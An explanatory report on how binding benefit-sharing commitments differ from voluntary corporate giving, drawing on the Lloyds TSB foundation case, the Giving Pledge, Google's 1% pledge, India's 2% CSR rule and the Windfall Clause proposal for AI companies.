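# Enforceable benefit-sharing by companies and voluntary corporate philanthropy

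## What separates an obligation to share from corporate giving

Companies pass part of what they earn to people who are neither their owners nor their staff, either as a gift or as a legal debt. A company can reduce or stop its gifts, but recipients can sue for money it owes them. The two may come to the same sum in a good year, but the legal difference matters when the company would rather not pay.

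Corporate philanthropy is giving in which the company decides the amount, timing and recipients, and may change them. It is part of corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's wider social and environmental policies, which the company usually chooses and reports on itself. Writers use these terms loosely. *2026 Outlook for Corporate Citizenship and Philanthropy* (Tonello, 2026), a survey report from the business research group The Conference Board, treats CSR and "corporate citizenship" as one practice made up of philanthropy, employee volunteering and partnerships with nonprofits.

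A benefit-sharing commitment is a company's promise to give a stated part of its value (money, shares, products or services) to people other than its owners and staff. It is enforceable if someone outside the company can compel the company to keep it through a court, a regulator or a right of ownership. Many such commitments are not enforceable, although the term sounds legal.

### Where the term "benefit-sharing" comes from

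The idea of benefit-sharing comes from international law. Morgera (2016), in *The need for an international legal concept of fair and equitable benefit-sharing*, finds the earliest wording in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. Nobody has settled what that right requires. The idea became more established through disputes over natural resources. In the 1970s, newly independent states pressed for control of the resources inside their borders and for a share of those outside any country's borders, such as minerals on the deep seabed and the Moon.

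Benefit sharing next extended to genetic resources. According to *Benefit sharing* (Dauda and Dierickx, 2013), poorer countries came to distrust the idea that plants and microbes were a common heritage of humankind, because it let foreign researchers take them without paying. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 treated genetic resources as the property of states, which could grant access in return for agreed benefits, and the Nagoya Protocol of 2010 required countries to back such deals with national law. A community in the Amazon might let scientists collect a medicinal plant in exchange for royalties or the finished medicine. Benefits can also include information, technical support or a say in managing the resource.

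Dauda and Dierickx quote one definition of benefit-sharing in which the users of a resource give its providers a portion of the profits "to achieve justice in exchange". On this view, the providers have a moral right to part of the proceeds because they contributed something, whereas philanthropy requires no such right. *Is benefit sharing with research participants lawful in South Africa?*, an article on genomics, makes the same claim for people who let researchers use their tissue samples, and who "are owed some share of these gains". The older common-heritage version of benefit-sharing is based on equality instead, so people have a claim whether or not they contributed.

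### How much companies give

US corporations gave charities an estimated $43.67 billion in 2025, about 7% of all American giving, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). The corporate figure includes cash, goods and services, and grants from company foundations (NonProfit PRO, *Giving USA 2026*, 2026). Corporate giving rose 3.1% from 2024 but was flat after inflation. Since 2020, it has risen almost 30% after inflation, according to Fortune (2026).

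Companies gave away only about 1.0% of their pre-tax profits in 2025, which totaled $4,214 billion in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Corporate profits* (2026) series. The same gifts were 1.2% of the $3,687 billion reported under a narrower measure of profits in the Bureau's *Corporate business* (2026) series.

The typical large company gives a smaller share than that. *Corporate social investments are shifting* (Stobbe, 2026) reports a median of 0.39% of pre-tax profit in 2025, using survey data from Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose (CECP), a network of big companies. The two percentages measure different things, because the national figure is a total, which a few very generous companies can raise, while the 0.39% is for the company in the middle and counts only tax-deductible contributions.

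Companies are free to change how much they give voluntarily, and many do. CECP's *Giving in Numbers® 2026 Edition Data Reveals a Stark Divide* (2026) compared 139 companies across two years and found that 52% spent less on communities in 2025 than in 2024, even though the median rose to $23.5 million. Stobbe writes that corporate giving has risen and fallen with pre-tax profit over two decades. Of the 70 corporate citizenship leaders in Tonello's survey, 21% planned to cut cash grants in 2026 and 19% planned to raise them, and the steepest net declines were in politically exposed causes such as racial and gender equality. From 2026, US companies can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 1% of taxable income, and some are considering combining several years of grants into one to exceed that threshold.

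### Six questions to put to any commitment

The label on a commitment is a poor guide to its legal character. Six questions do better.

1. What must the company give? It may be a fixed sum, a number of shares, a product, or a percentage of some base, meaning the quantity (profit, say, or revenue) from which one calculates the payment.
2. What triggers it? The trigger is the event or threshold that makes a payment fall due, such as the end of a financial year or a certain level of profit.
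3. Who receives it? A named organisation can notice a missing payment and complain. "Society" cannot.
4. Who can compel it? Here the issue is usually standing, the legal right to bring a case before a court.
5. Who checks it? An outside auditor or a recipient with access to the accounts may do so. Often only the company does.
6. Who can change it? The amendment rule states who can alter or end the commitment, and with whose consent.

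Whether a company has an obligation to share depends on who can enforce its promise and who can change it. If the company can change the promise alone, a right to sue offers little protection, because the company can rewrite the terms before a case reaches court. Other factors determine how much the obligation is worth.

### Why "binding" and "measurable" are separate properties

A commitment can include an exact number without being legally binding, though people often take the number as a sign that the commitment is firm. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) divide the legal strength of a rule into obligation (whether it legally binds the parties), precision (how clearly it defines what they must do) and delegation (how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it). They write that each "can vary independently".

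The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound the states that joined it, but mostly in general terms that sometimes only urged action. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was binding and precise, but it gave outside bodies hardly any authority to implement it.

Whether a company's promise is legally binding is separate from whether it can be measured. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, have a legal duty to weigh that purpose against shareholders' returns, but this duty can't be quantified. If a company pledges exactly 1% of its profit in a press release, the pledge is easy to measure, but the company can withdraw it at any time. The ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, a body of genetics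 researchers, once proposed that research organisations set aside 1–3% of their profits for charitable work in developing countries, but the proposal was not binding.

A vague duty can still be effective if someone independent interprets it. Abbott and colleagues cite the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, as an imprecise rule that works because strong outside authority backs it. Vagueness weakens a duty most when the party that made the promise also decides what it means. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita gave an example in a 2024 article on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the AI developer OpenAI. Musk relied on a supposed founding agreement to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, "for the public benefit when applicable". Tallarita doubted that this was a contract, and pointed out that even if it was, OpenAI's board would decide when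 the public benefit was applicable.

### Sharing $100 million a year in three ways

A company that pays $1 billion a year in dividends and wants $100 million a year to go to public causes could (a) make a gift each year, (b) sign a contract to pay an independent trust $100 million each year, or (c) transfer 10% of its shares to the trust, which would collect a tenth of the dividends.

| | (a) Annual gift | (b) Contract with a trust | (c) Shares the trust owns |
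|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company give? | Whatever it chooses this year | $100 million | A tenth of any dividend |
| What triggers it? | A decision by management or the board | A date in the contract | The declaration of a dividend |
| Who receives it? | Charities the company picks | The trust | The trust |
| Who can compel it? | Nobody | The trust, in court | The trust, once the company has declared a dividend |
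| Who checks it? | The company | The trust, if the contract gives it access to information | The company's auditors, and the trust as a shareholder |
| Who can change it? | The company | The company and the trust together | The board sets the dividend; the trust decides whether to sell |

If profits halve, the company can halve the gift or drop it. Under the contract, it still owes the trust $100 million, because the debt is fixed regardless of profit. The trust ranks ahead of the shareholders, but if the company fails, it ranks alongside the other unsecured creditors. A trust that owns a tenth of the shares gets only $50 million if the board cuts the total dividend to $500 million, and its tenth of the votes gives it little power to prevent the cut. If the total dividend instead grows tenfold to $10 billion, the shares yield $1 billion a year, while the contract still yields $100 million.

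A new chief executive with other priorities mainly threatens the gift. In Tonello's survey, 27% of citizenship leaders named limited support from the chief executive or senior leadership as an obstacle. The contract binds the company whoever runs it, so a new chief executive must pay or persuade the trust to accept different terms. With the shares, new management might persuade the board to retain profits and pay no dividend. The trust would lose income, but it would still own a tenth of the company that kept the money.

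If someone buys the company, the buyer inherits no duty to continue the gift. The effect on the contract depends on the form of the sale. If the buyer acquires the company's shares, the company still owes the debt. If the buyer takes only the assets, then unless the contract provides otherwise, the debt generally stays with the seller, which may have little left to pay it. The trust with shares sells them like any other owner. If the company sold for $20 billion, the trust would receive $2 billion, which it would have to invest to replace the lost dividends.

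The British banking group TSB made an arrangement close to the contract when it listed on the stock market in 1986. It signed deeds to pay four charitable foundations a total of 1% of its pre-tax profits, which was more tax-efficient than giving them shares and paying dividends. The UK Supreme Court's *Lloyds TSB Foundation for Scotland v Lloyds Banking Group Plc (Scotland)* (2013) dealt with a later version of one of those deeds. Lloyds, which had become the paying company, owed the Scottish foundation the greater of £38,920 and a small percentage of its pre-tax profits, net of losses. Its 2009 accounts showed a profit of about £1 billion, but only because an £11 billion paper gain from taking over another bank, HBOS, had covered a loss of more than £10 billion. The foundation claimed £3,543,333, but the judges held that the deed meant realised profits, so the foundation received £38,920.

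The binding contract paid almost nothing in a bad year because its terms allowed for that. But the foundation could argue its claim through three levels of court, and it won at the second. A charity hoping for a gift would have had no legal claim to argue. The bank could not easily get out of the contract either. Lord Hope added that Scots law does not let a court adjust a contract merely because performing it has turned out differently from what the parties had in mind.

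### The case for discretion and the case for obligation

Discretion lets a company quickly send money to a flooded town, or drop a programme that has stopped working, without a counterparty's permission. Discretion may also bring in money that a binding rule would not, since a board that would refuse a permanent charge on its profits might agree to a yearly gift. That argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the gifts that a stricter rule would have deterred.

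Tallarita wants AI companies to accept outside enforcement, but he concedes that they need considerable discretion. He argues that no contract can settle in advance which chief executive to hire or how to balance business against social needs, and that no company in a cutting-edge field could compete under too many fixed constraints. These objections apply more to contracts that require good judgment than to those that require payment, because a payment formula is far easier to write down than a duty to be careful. Still, the Lloyds case shows that accounting rules the drafters did not anticipate can complicate even a formula.

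The case for obligation starts with recipients' need for predictable income. A clinic that hires nurses, for example, needs to know how much money it will have next year. In a set of companies that Stobbe followed for three years, median spending on health and social services fell from $4.95 million in 2023 to $3.55 million in 2025, and a charity hoping for a renewal has no legal recourse against such a cut. A recipient with an enforceable right, like a creditor, can plan or borrow against the income, and it can criticise the company without risking next year's money. A donor that can stop at any time has influence over the charities it funds even if it never makes a threat. Companies also want something back from their giving. About a third of the leaders in Tonello's survey listed the difficulty of proving business value among the obstacles to their work.

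However, making benefit-sharing legally binding does not remove the unequal power between the parties. Morgera reviews the field studies in the 2024 book *Fair and Equitable Benefit-Sharing in International Law* and concludes that benefit-sharing rarely achieves its stated aims of fairness and often entrenches the inequality it was meant to reduce. In many of those arrangements, a poor community faces a government or foreign investor with far better lawyers. A right to sue helps only a recipient that can afford to use it, so the recipient's identity matters as well as the contract's terms. Abbott and colleagues also do not assume that harder law is always better, since looser forms can suit parties who would otherwise agree to nothing. Discretion seems better for small gifts that respond to events, but the argument for obligation gets stronger as the sums grow and more people come to depend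 on them.

### Why AI firms raise the stakes

Advanced AI could make the sums very large and leave many people dependent on them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons to expect concentrated wealth: automation can move income from wages to the owners of capital, AI markets may tend towards a few dominant firms, and systems that carry skills from one field to another favour companies that operate in many. It defines a "windfall" as profits of at least about 1% of world output, which the researchers considered unlikely but not implausible. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter of what all US corporations earned before tax in 2025. A company with $1 trillion in profit that gave at the median rate of 0.39% would give $3.9 billion, and its managers would choose where the money went. The proposed clause, a binding advance promise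 to give away a rising share of extreme profits, would remove much of that choice. Investors push against such a commitment, since AI companies need enormous funding and, as Tallarita notes, those who supply it usually ask for control in return. People who lose their work to automation will in most cases have signed nothing with the company responsible, so they can only ask for a share unless a contract, a trust or a statute gives someone standing on their behalf.

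## Deciding whether a voluntary pledge is enough

A company that refuses to sign a binding commitment can still make a public promise and ask people to trust it. Past promises give some idea of when that trust is reasonable, but the evidence is patchy because people who make pledges rarely have to publish what they did to fulfill them.

### The Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge is the best-known promise to give away wealth, but it is only an analogy for what companies do because individuals make it. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. Very rich people who sign it promise publicly to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise is moral rather than legal, and the Pledge's administrators do not track who has given what.

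In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Policy Studies, an American centre that works on inequality, tried to track the giving themselves. They counted 256 signatories, treating a couple or family as one. They estimated each signatory's gifts from foundations' tax returns, press coverage and donors' own statements, then calculated those gifts as a share of the gifts plus the signatory's remaining wealth. Laura and John Arnold, for example, had given away about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so their share was 62%. They were the only living American signatories from 2010 who had given away more than half. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had done so.

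Fortune reported this in a headline as nine of 256 billionaires following through, which is misleading because the researchers assessed only the Americans who signed in 2010 and the Americans who had died, 65 signatories in all. Living signatories can also still keep the promise through their wills. The dead are a fairer test, and only eight of those 22 kept the pledge, which is a poor result, though some of the estates were unsettled. The researchers say that 13 fell short, which leaves one unexplained. The figure for the living may also be too harsh, because it covers only the 32 signatories from 2010 who are still billionaires. It omits 11 who are not, seven of whom dropped below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away.

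The Giving Pledge disputes the count, saying that the data are incomplete and that the study excluded gifts to foundations (statement quoted in Lutz, 2025, *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge*). The second complaint does not seem right. The Arnolds gave mostly to their own foundation and still passed, and about $164 billion of the $206 billion that the study credits to the 2010 signatories went to private foundations. The complaint about data is fairer, because some people give anonymously and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and recommend grants later) do not have to name their donors.

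People disagree about when a gift counts. The foundations of living signatories who joined the Giving Pledge in 2010 held $120 billion in 2023 and paid out a median of 9.2% that year. If money counts only once it reaches a working charity, these signatories have given less than the headline figures suggest.

When a donor's wealth grows quickly, a promise to give away a share of it also grows, and becomes harder to keep each year the donor waits. The 32 remaining billionaires were 283% richer than in 2010, or 166% after inflation, and had given an average of 17.8% of their wealth. They would have had to give another $367 billion to reach half.

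*George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) still uses the 2025 count. In *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026), the Pledge's interim head said that many signatories had already met their commitments, but gave no number. Thiel, an investor, has encouraged some signatories to remove their names. Signing does not seem necessary for generosity, since Soros has given away 76% of his fortune without doing so.

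Buffett's own pledge shows that other parts of a donor's plan can change even if the total does not. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth. When he died on December 1, 2026, he had given at least $66 billion and had about $157.5 billion left, according to Hanson (2026) in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* By the formula above, he had given about 30%, and the rest is due to go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. But in July 2026 he left the Gates Foundation out of his midyear gift for the first time in two decades, after giving it more than $47 billion. In 2010 he also wanted the money spent within ten years of his estate being settled, whereas the 2034 deadline covers only the transfer of the shares. The public may well get everything Buffett promised, but a charity that had counted on his gifts would have had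 to change its plans.

### Google's 1%

Google made its promise as a company, in the *Founders' IPO Letter* to investors that accompanied its 2004 stock market listing. Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote that they intended to contribute employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to a new foundation. Investors could not have held the company to much based on that sentence, because it states an intention, the percentage is approximate, and "in some form" could mean almost anything.

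A year later, Google made the promise more precise. In *About Google.org*, Sandberg (2005) explained that the company would donate or invest 3 million shares (1% of those outstanding after the listing) over up to 20 years, as well as 1% of each year's profit. Google put $90 million into the Google Foundation, but expected to give it nothing more for the foreseeable future. Google.org, a unit inside the company that could also invest in for-profit businesses, would do most of the work. NextBillion (2005), reprinting a newspaper report, valued the shares at more than $900 million and noted that the donations had no fixed schedule. One percent of profit would have been about $4 million in 2004.

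Google could also change its plans. In January 2008, Google.org announced five initiatives that its director expected to guide its grants for five to ten years. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* found that, after a review later that year, Google.org ended one of them, support for entrepreneurs in developing countries, except for grants already promised. Nonprofits that had hoped for funding had little warning. By about 2010, Google.org had made only $100 million in grants and investments, while Google was earning $6.5 billion a year. Google still considered its goal met because its donations, gifts in kind and free advertising for charities came to $170 million in 2009.

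Later totals don't settle whether Google kept its promise. Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* puts funding since 2004 at nearly $6 billion, including contributions from employees, and lists $18 billion of donated products separately. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, reported roughly $540 billion in profit from 2004 to 2024, so 1% of profit is about $5.4 billion. The 3 million shares add $900 million at their 2005 price, and the share price has since risen many times over. Google therefore seems to have fallen short if only cash counts. If free advertising and software also count, at the value Google gives them, it has come much closer and may have exceeded the promise, depending on the date used to value the shares. The original wording permits either reading, and no outsider was responsible for deciding which applied.

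Google did better with a narrower pledge. In 2017 it promised $1 billion to nonprofits over five years, and at the end it reported a total of more than $2 billion, again including employees' contributions. The amount and deadline were clear to anyone, and stating both also makes slow progress visible. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, pledged $10 billion through his Earth Fund. *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026) reports that about a quarter of it has been distributed, with four years left.

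### The racial equity pledges of 2020

After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, large American companies promised money to reduce racial inequality. In 2021, the Washington Post journalists Tracy Jan, Jena McGregor and Meghan Hoyer checked the promises of the 50 biggest public companies. Their count relied partly on what the companies told the newspaper and was not a formal audit.

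The pledges added up to $49.5 billion. About $45.2 billion of that was loans and investments the companies could profit from, and more than half of this was mortgages. Grants came to about $4.2 billion. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America accounted for nearly all of the lending and investment.

A mortgage can help a family that other lenders have turned away, but a bank expects to get its money back with interest, and some of the lending might have happened anyway. Companies were giving up less than a tenth of the $49.5 billion they pledged. Checking whether a company spent what it pledged does not help much if the pledge mixes gifts with ordinary business.

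### What AI companies promised the White House

A systematic study has also examined voluntary promises by AI companies, although these were mainly about safety. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what the models could do, and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

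Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company scored a point if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

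These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ considerably from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required disclosure, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the companies that scored zero on securing model weights mostly did not develop models. A company could also score well for things it was already doing, since the study could not establish whether the promise had changed any company's behaviour.

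The results bear on benefit-sharing only indirectly. One commitment covered using AI for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, but it set no amount. A payment is easier to verify than a security practice if the recipient can see the accounts. The results are more useful for designing pledges. The White House created no way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues had to invent the criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and suggest that companies publish a report about six months after signing. This would take very little effort, and a company that will not agree to it is asking others to rely heavily on its word.

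### India's 2% rule

India requires some companies to spend part of their profits on corporate social responsibility (CSR). Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013, in force since April 2014, applies to any company that had a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, turnover of at least 10 billion rupees, or net profit of at least 50 million rupees in the previous financial year. The profit threshold is well under $1 million, so the law covers many medium-sized companies. Each must spend at least 2% of its average net profit over the preceding three years on CSR. For example, a company with profits of 40, 50 and 90 million rupees has an average profit of 60 million rupees and must spend at least 1.2 million.

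The law sets when a company must spend the 2% and what that percentage is calculated from, but the company still chooses among a broad list of causes and picks the projects. A potential recipient, such as a village school, cannot sue for a share of the money.

At first, the rule was "comply or explain". A company that spent too little had to give its reasons in the board's annual report, but it could keep the money. Parliament voted for tougher rules in 2019, including possible prison terms for company officers, then replaced the prison terms with civil fines before the rules took effect in January 2021. A company must now transfer unspent money to a government-approved fund within six months of the end of the financial year. If the money belongs to a continuing project, the company can instead put it in a special bank account and has three years to spend it. A company that fails to make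 the transfer faces a fine of twice the amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less, and its responsible officers face smaller fines. Because 10 million rupees is not much to a large company, the more important change is that companies can no longer keep the money they fail to spend.

Researchers can use the thresholds to estimate the law's effect. Companies just above and just below a threshold are probably much alike, except that the law applies only to those above it, so a difference that emerges between them after 2014 is probably due to the law. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared covered and uncovered companies before and after the law took effect. They found that the law increased CSR spending, even in the years when companies could explain instead of paying. Companies that had been spending less than 2% raised their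 spending, but large companies that had been spending more than 2% reduced theirs.

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) also found that companies which had given voluntarily before the law reduced their CSR spending and advertised more afterwards. They explain this by arguing that voluntary giving loses much of its value as a signal to customers once every competitor has to give too. Another possibility is that managers took 2% as the official view of what was enough. Either way, a legal minimum can lead the most generous companies to cut their giving towards that minimum. Total spending still rose, so this does not make the law a failure, but anyone estimating what a mandate will raise should subtract the gifts it displaces.

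Shareholders did not expect to gain from the rule. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, used the threshold comparison and share-price movements around the law's passage to estimate that the rule reduced affected companies' share prices by 4.1% on average, though companies that advertised heavily did not suffer. The fall seems large for a charge of 2% of profit, so investors may also have feared further demands from the government. The result fits the idea that companies left to themselves choose the giving that helps their business, which is a reason not to expect voluntary giving to grow much beyond that.

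Some of the measured rise may be existing spending relabelled as CSR. Companies had less reason to report CSR separately before the law, so donations they had always made could show up as new spending. To limit this, the rules exclude spending in the normal course of business, benefits only for employees, and political donations. They cannot easily stop a company from choosing the eligible project that most improves its own image. The threshold studies are better evidence that reported spending rose than that communities received the same amount in additional help.

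The law set how much companies had to spend but left open who would benefit, and the money did not go mainly to the places that needed it most. Companies' filings with the government show that education and health received the most, and that Maharashtra, a rich industrial state that includes Mumbai, received far more than Bihar, one of the poorest. The law encourages this imbalance by telling companies to give preference to the areas around their operations. The government also influenced where the money went by ruling in March 2020 that donations to PM CARES, the prime minister's new emergency fund, would count towards the 2%.

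### A test for when a pledge will do

A rough way to judge a pledge is to compare what the company would save by breaking it with what it would lose. Suppose a company owes an amount *A*, outsiders would notice a default with probability *p*, and the resulting damage to its reputation would cost it *L*. A company that cared only about money would pay if *A* was less than *p* × *L*.

Suppose a company has pledged $5 million, due next year. If there is a 50% chance that someone notices a default, and angry customers and staff would then cost the company $20 million, the expected loss from defaulting is $10 million, so the company should pay. A company that had pledged 10% of its profits and earned $1 trillion in profit, the scale considered in the Windfall Clause proposal, would owe $100 billion. With the same chance of detection, the damage would have to exceed $200 billion to make paying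 worthwhile. Many managers keep promises because they think they should, so this calculation underestimates how likely some companies are to pay. It is still a sensible basis for planning, because we can't yet know the character of the managers who will decide.

A voluntary pledge is probably enough if the sum is small relative to the company's profits, the payment is due within a few years, and the company depends on the goodwill of people who will notice whether it pays. Google's five-year pledge roughly fits these conditions. A vague promise lowers *p*, because nobody can expose a default without knowing what the company owed. Before relying on a pledge, one should ask for a fixed amount or formula, a date, a rule on whether loans and products count, and a public report. If the company misses an early payment, there is still time to seek a firmer commitment.

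Large sums call for a binding obligation because the temptation to default grows with the payment, while the value of the company's reputation may not. The co-founders of the AI developer Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Canelakes (2026) values at $112 billion in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. That pledge is far too large to judge by how companies handle small annual gifts.

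A voluntary pledge is riskier to rely on when the event that triggers payment is far off. By the time payment is due, the people who made the promise may have left and the public may have forgotten it. In the meantime, the company makes no payments that would show whether it is reliable, so a pledge to share profits that might arrive in 15 years could look sound until the money is due.

A change of control can undo even a pledge with a good record, because the buyer never made the pledge and inherits no duty to honor it. If a sale or merger is likely before the money is due, the pledge needs a legal form that survives the sale. The time to ask for one is before the company becomes so valuable that the pledge would be expensive to keep.

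## Setting the trigger, the base and the amount

A binding promise to share profits needs a rule for when payment starts and how much the company owes. The best-developed rule for AI companies is the Windfall Clause, under which a company promises in advance to share extreme profits. O’Keefe and colleagues outlined it in a 2019 paper and expanded it in a 2020 report.

The expected cost of the promise is low if a company signs while enormous profits are still unlikely. In the 2019 paper's example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under the proposed rates it would then owe about $488 billion a year (in 2010 dollars). After discounting for the wait and the low odds, the researchers put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, although their stated discount rate of 10% gives about $1 billion. Either figure is manageable for a very large company. The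 biggest corporate donor of 2015, the drugmaker Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in cash. But the expected cost is proportional to the odds, so a company that put its chances at 10% would face ten times as much.

### The bands and the formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a simpler windfall clause in 2014. Shareholders would keep everything up to a ceiling of perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and humanity would get the rest. A company at the ceiling would gain nothing by earning more, and growth and inflation would eventually make trillion-dollar earnings ordinary.

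O'Keefe and colleagues avoid both problems. They set the thresholds as percentages of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and let the company keep at least half of every extra dollar. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, as with income tax. They offer these bands as an illustration and expect a final version to differ.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts world output of just over $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The table applies the bands to two imaginary companies, one earning $500 billion a year before tax and the other $3 trillion.

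| Band (share of world output) | Profit in the band | Rate | $500 billion company owes | $3 trillion company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $128 billion | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% | $3.72 billion | $11.52 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% | $0 | $344 billion |
| Above 10% | Over $12.8 trillion | 50% | $0 | $0 |
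| Total | | | $3.72 billion | $355.52 billion |
| Share of all profit | | | 0.74% | 11.9% |

If *P* is the company's profit before tax and *W* is world output in the same year, the payment *D* is:

D = 0.01 × max(0, min(P, 0.01W) − 0.001W) + 0.20 × max(0, min(P, 0.1W) − 0.01W) + 0.50 × max(0, P − 0.1W)

Each of the three terms picks out the profit in one band and multiplies it by that band's rate.

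The total owed rises smoothly under the bands, which reduces the incentive for avoidance. The first dollar of profit above 1% of world output adds 20 cents to the bill. If the 20% rate instead applied to a company's whole profit once it passed that threshold, the same dollar would add more than $240 billion, giving managers a strong reason to keep profit below it.

The 1% band raises little money, as the researchers intended. Small early payments give the recipient practice in handling the money and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The band is also less demanding than it looks, because the company earning $500 billion would give 0.74% of its profit, while American companies as a whole already give about 1.0% voluntarily. Nearly all the clause's effect comes from the 20% rate, which starts at $1.28 trillion.

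### Has any company reached the threshold?

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of only one company above the lowest threshold, the Saudi state oil producer Aramco. Apple was below it, with 2018 profits of about 0.06% of world output.

Several technology companies have since passed the lowest threshold. World output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so that threshold was $118.2 billion. The chipmaker NVIDIA earned $120.1 billion after tax in the financial year that ended in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and its profit before tax, which the clause counts, was higher. According to company accounts, three others also passed the threshold in their 2025 financial years. Alphabet earned about $132 billion after tax, while Apple earned about $133 billion and Microsoft about $124 billion before tax.

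NVIDIA's profits have grown quickly since then. It reported operating income of $63.7 billion and $77.5 billion for the two quarters to October 2026. Adding about $98 billion from the two quarters before, which NVIDIA seems to have stated on a slightly adjusted basis, gives roughly $240 billion over a year. If NVIDIA had signed the clause, it would owe about $1.1 billion, less than half a percent of that income. Its income is still less than a fifth of the way to the 20% band, and no other company is close to that band either. Whether the clause has been "triggered" therefore depends on which threshold is meant.

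The contract also has to specify how to measure world output. The IMF's April forecast for 2026 was $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With the larger figure, the company earning $3 trillion would owe about $175 billion instead of $356 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest naming a body such as the World Bank to supply the figure. The contract should also name the exact data series and its publication date.

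The main threshold may be too high. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. The arithmetic supports this objection. Ten companies earning $1 trillion each would take almost 8% of world output but owe only $87 billion in total, while a single company earning the same $10 trillion would owe about $1.76 trillion. Because the clause is based on each company's profits separately, it would miss a boom that made a dozen companies very rich while many people lost their jobs.

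Lower thresholds would cover more of these cases. If the 20% rate began at 0.5% of world output, a company with $1 trillion in profit would owe $77 billion instead of $8.7 billion. But signing would then cost companies more today, when several are already in the 1% band.

### Five possible bases

Profit is only one of the quantities from which a contract could calculate the payment.

| Base | What it measures | How a company could shrink it | Drafting rule |
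|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting profit | Sales minus costs | Move profit to an affiliate, or spend it on expansion | Count the whole corporate group and limit what it can deduct |
| Revenue | Sales before costs | Sell cheaply to an affiliate, or bundle AI with other products | Count sales to outside customers, at independent prices |
| One-off transfer of shares | A fraction of the company's ownership | Issue cheap new shares, or move the best business elsewhere | Protect the recipient against dilution and give it shares in any spin-off |
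| Returns above a cap | What investors have received compared with what they put in | Delay payouts, or create new shares with higher caps | Count every form of payout and cap every class of shares |
| Computing or AI services | Hours of computing or amount of use | Supply old chips or weaker models, valued at full price | Promise a percentage of capacity, at the quality paying customers get |

When the base is a shareholding, the terms covering new share issues need the most careful drafting. Suppose a trust owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the company issues another 100 million. The trust's stake falls from 10% to 5%, but if investors paid a fair price, the company is worth twice as much and the trust's shares have kept their value. The trust loses money if the company sells the new shares below market value, perhaps to insiders. A sensible rule therefore lets the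 trust buy new shares on the same terms as everyone else, or compensates it for issues below market value, and does not interfere with ordinary fundraising.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting a signatory issue preferred shares whose claim on windfall profits ranks ahead of the recipient's. This would help the company raise money, but the contract should cap the amount that can rank ahead, because otherwise the company could give most of the windfall to new investors.

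A transfer of shares can also depend on a trigger. The researchers describe a bond that a nonprofit holds and can convert into shares only once the company earns windfall profits. They also consider the company's market value a promising base, since managers can't easily push it down without angering shareholders. A company with a high market value may have no profit from which to pay cash, but it can pay in shares instead.

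Under a cap on returns, investors receive at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the recipient gets everything beyond it. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The multiple has to fall as the company becomes more valuable, or the cap will have no practical effect. Someone who buys in when a company is worth $500 billion would make 100 times their money only if it came to be worth $50 trillion, more than a third of current world output. The cap must also count money that investors make by selling their shares, because otherwise they could exceed it without the company ever paying a dividend.

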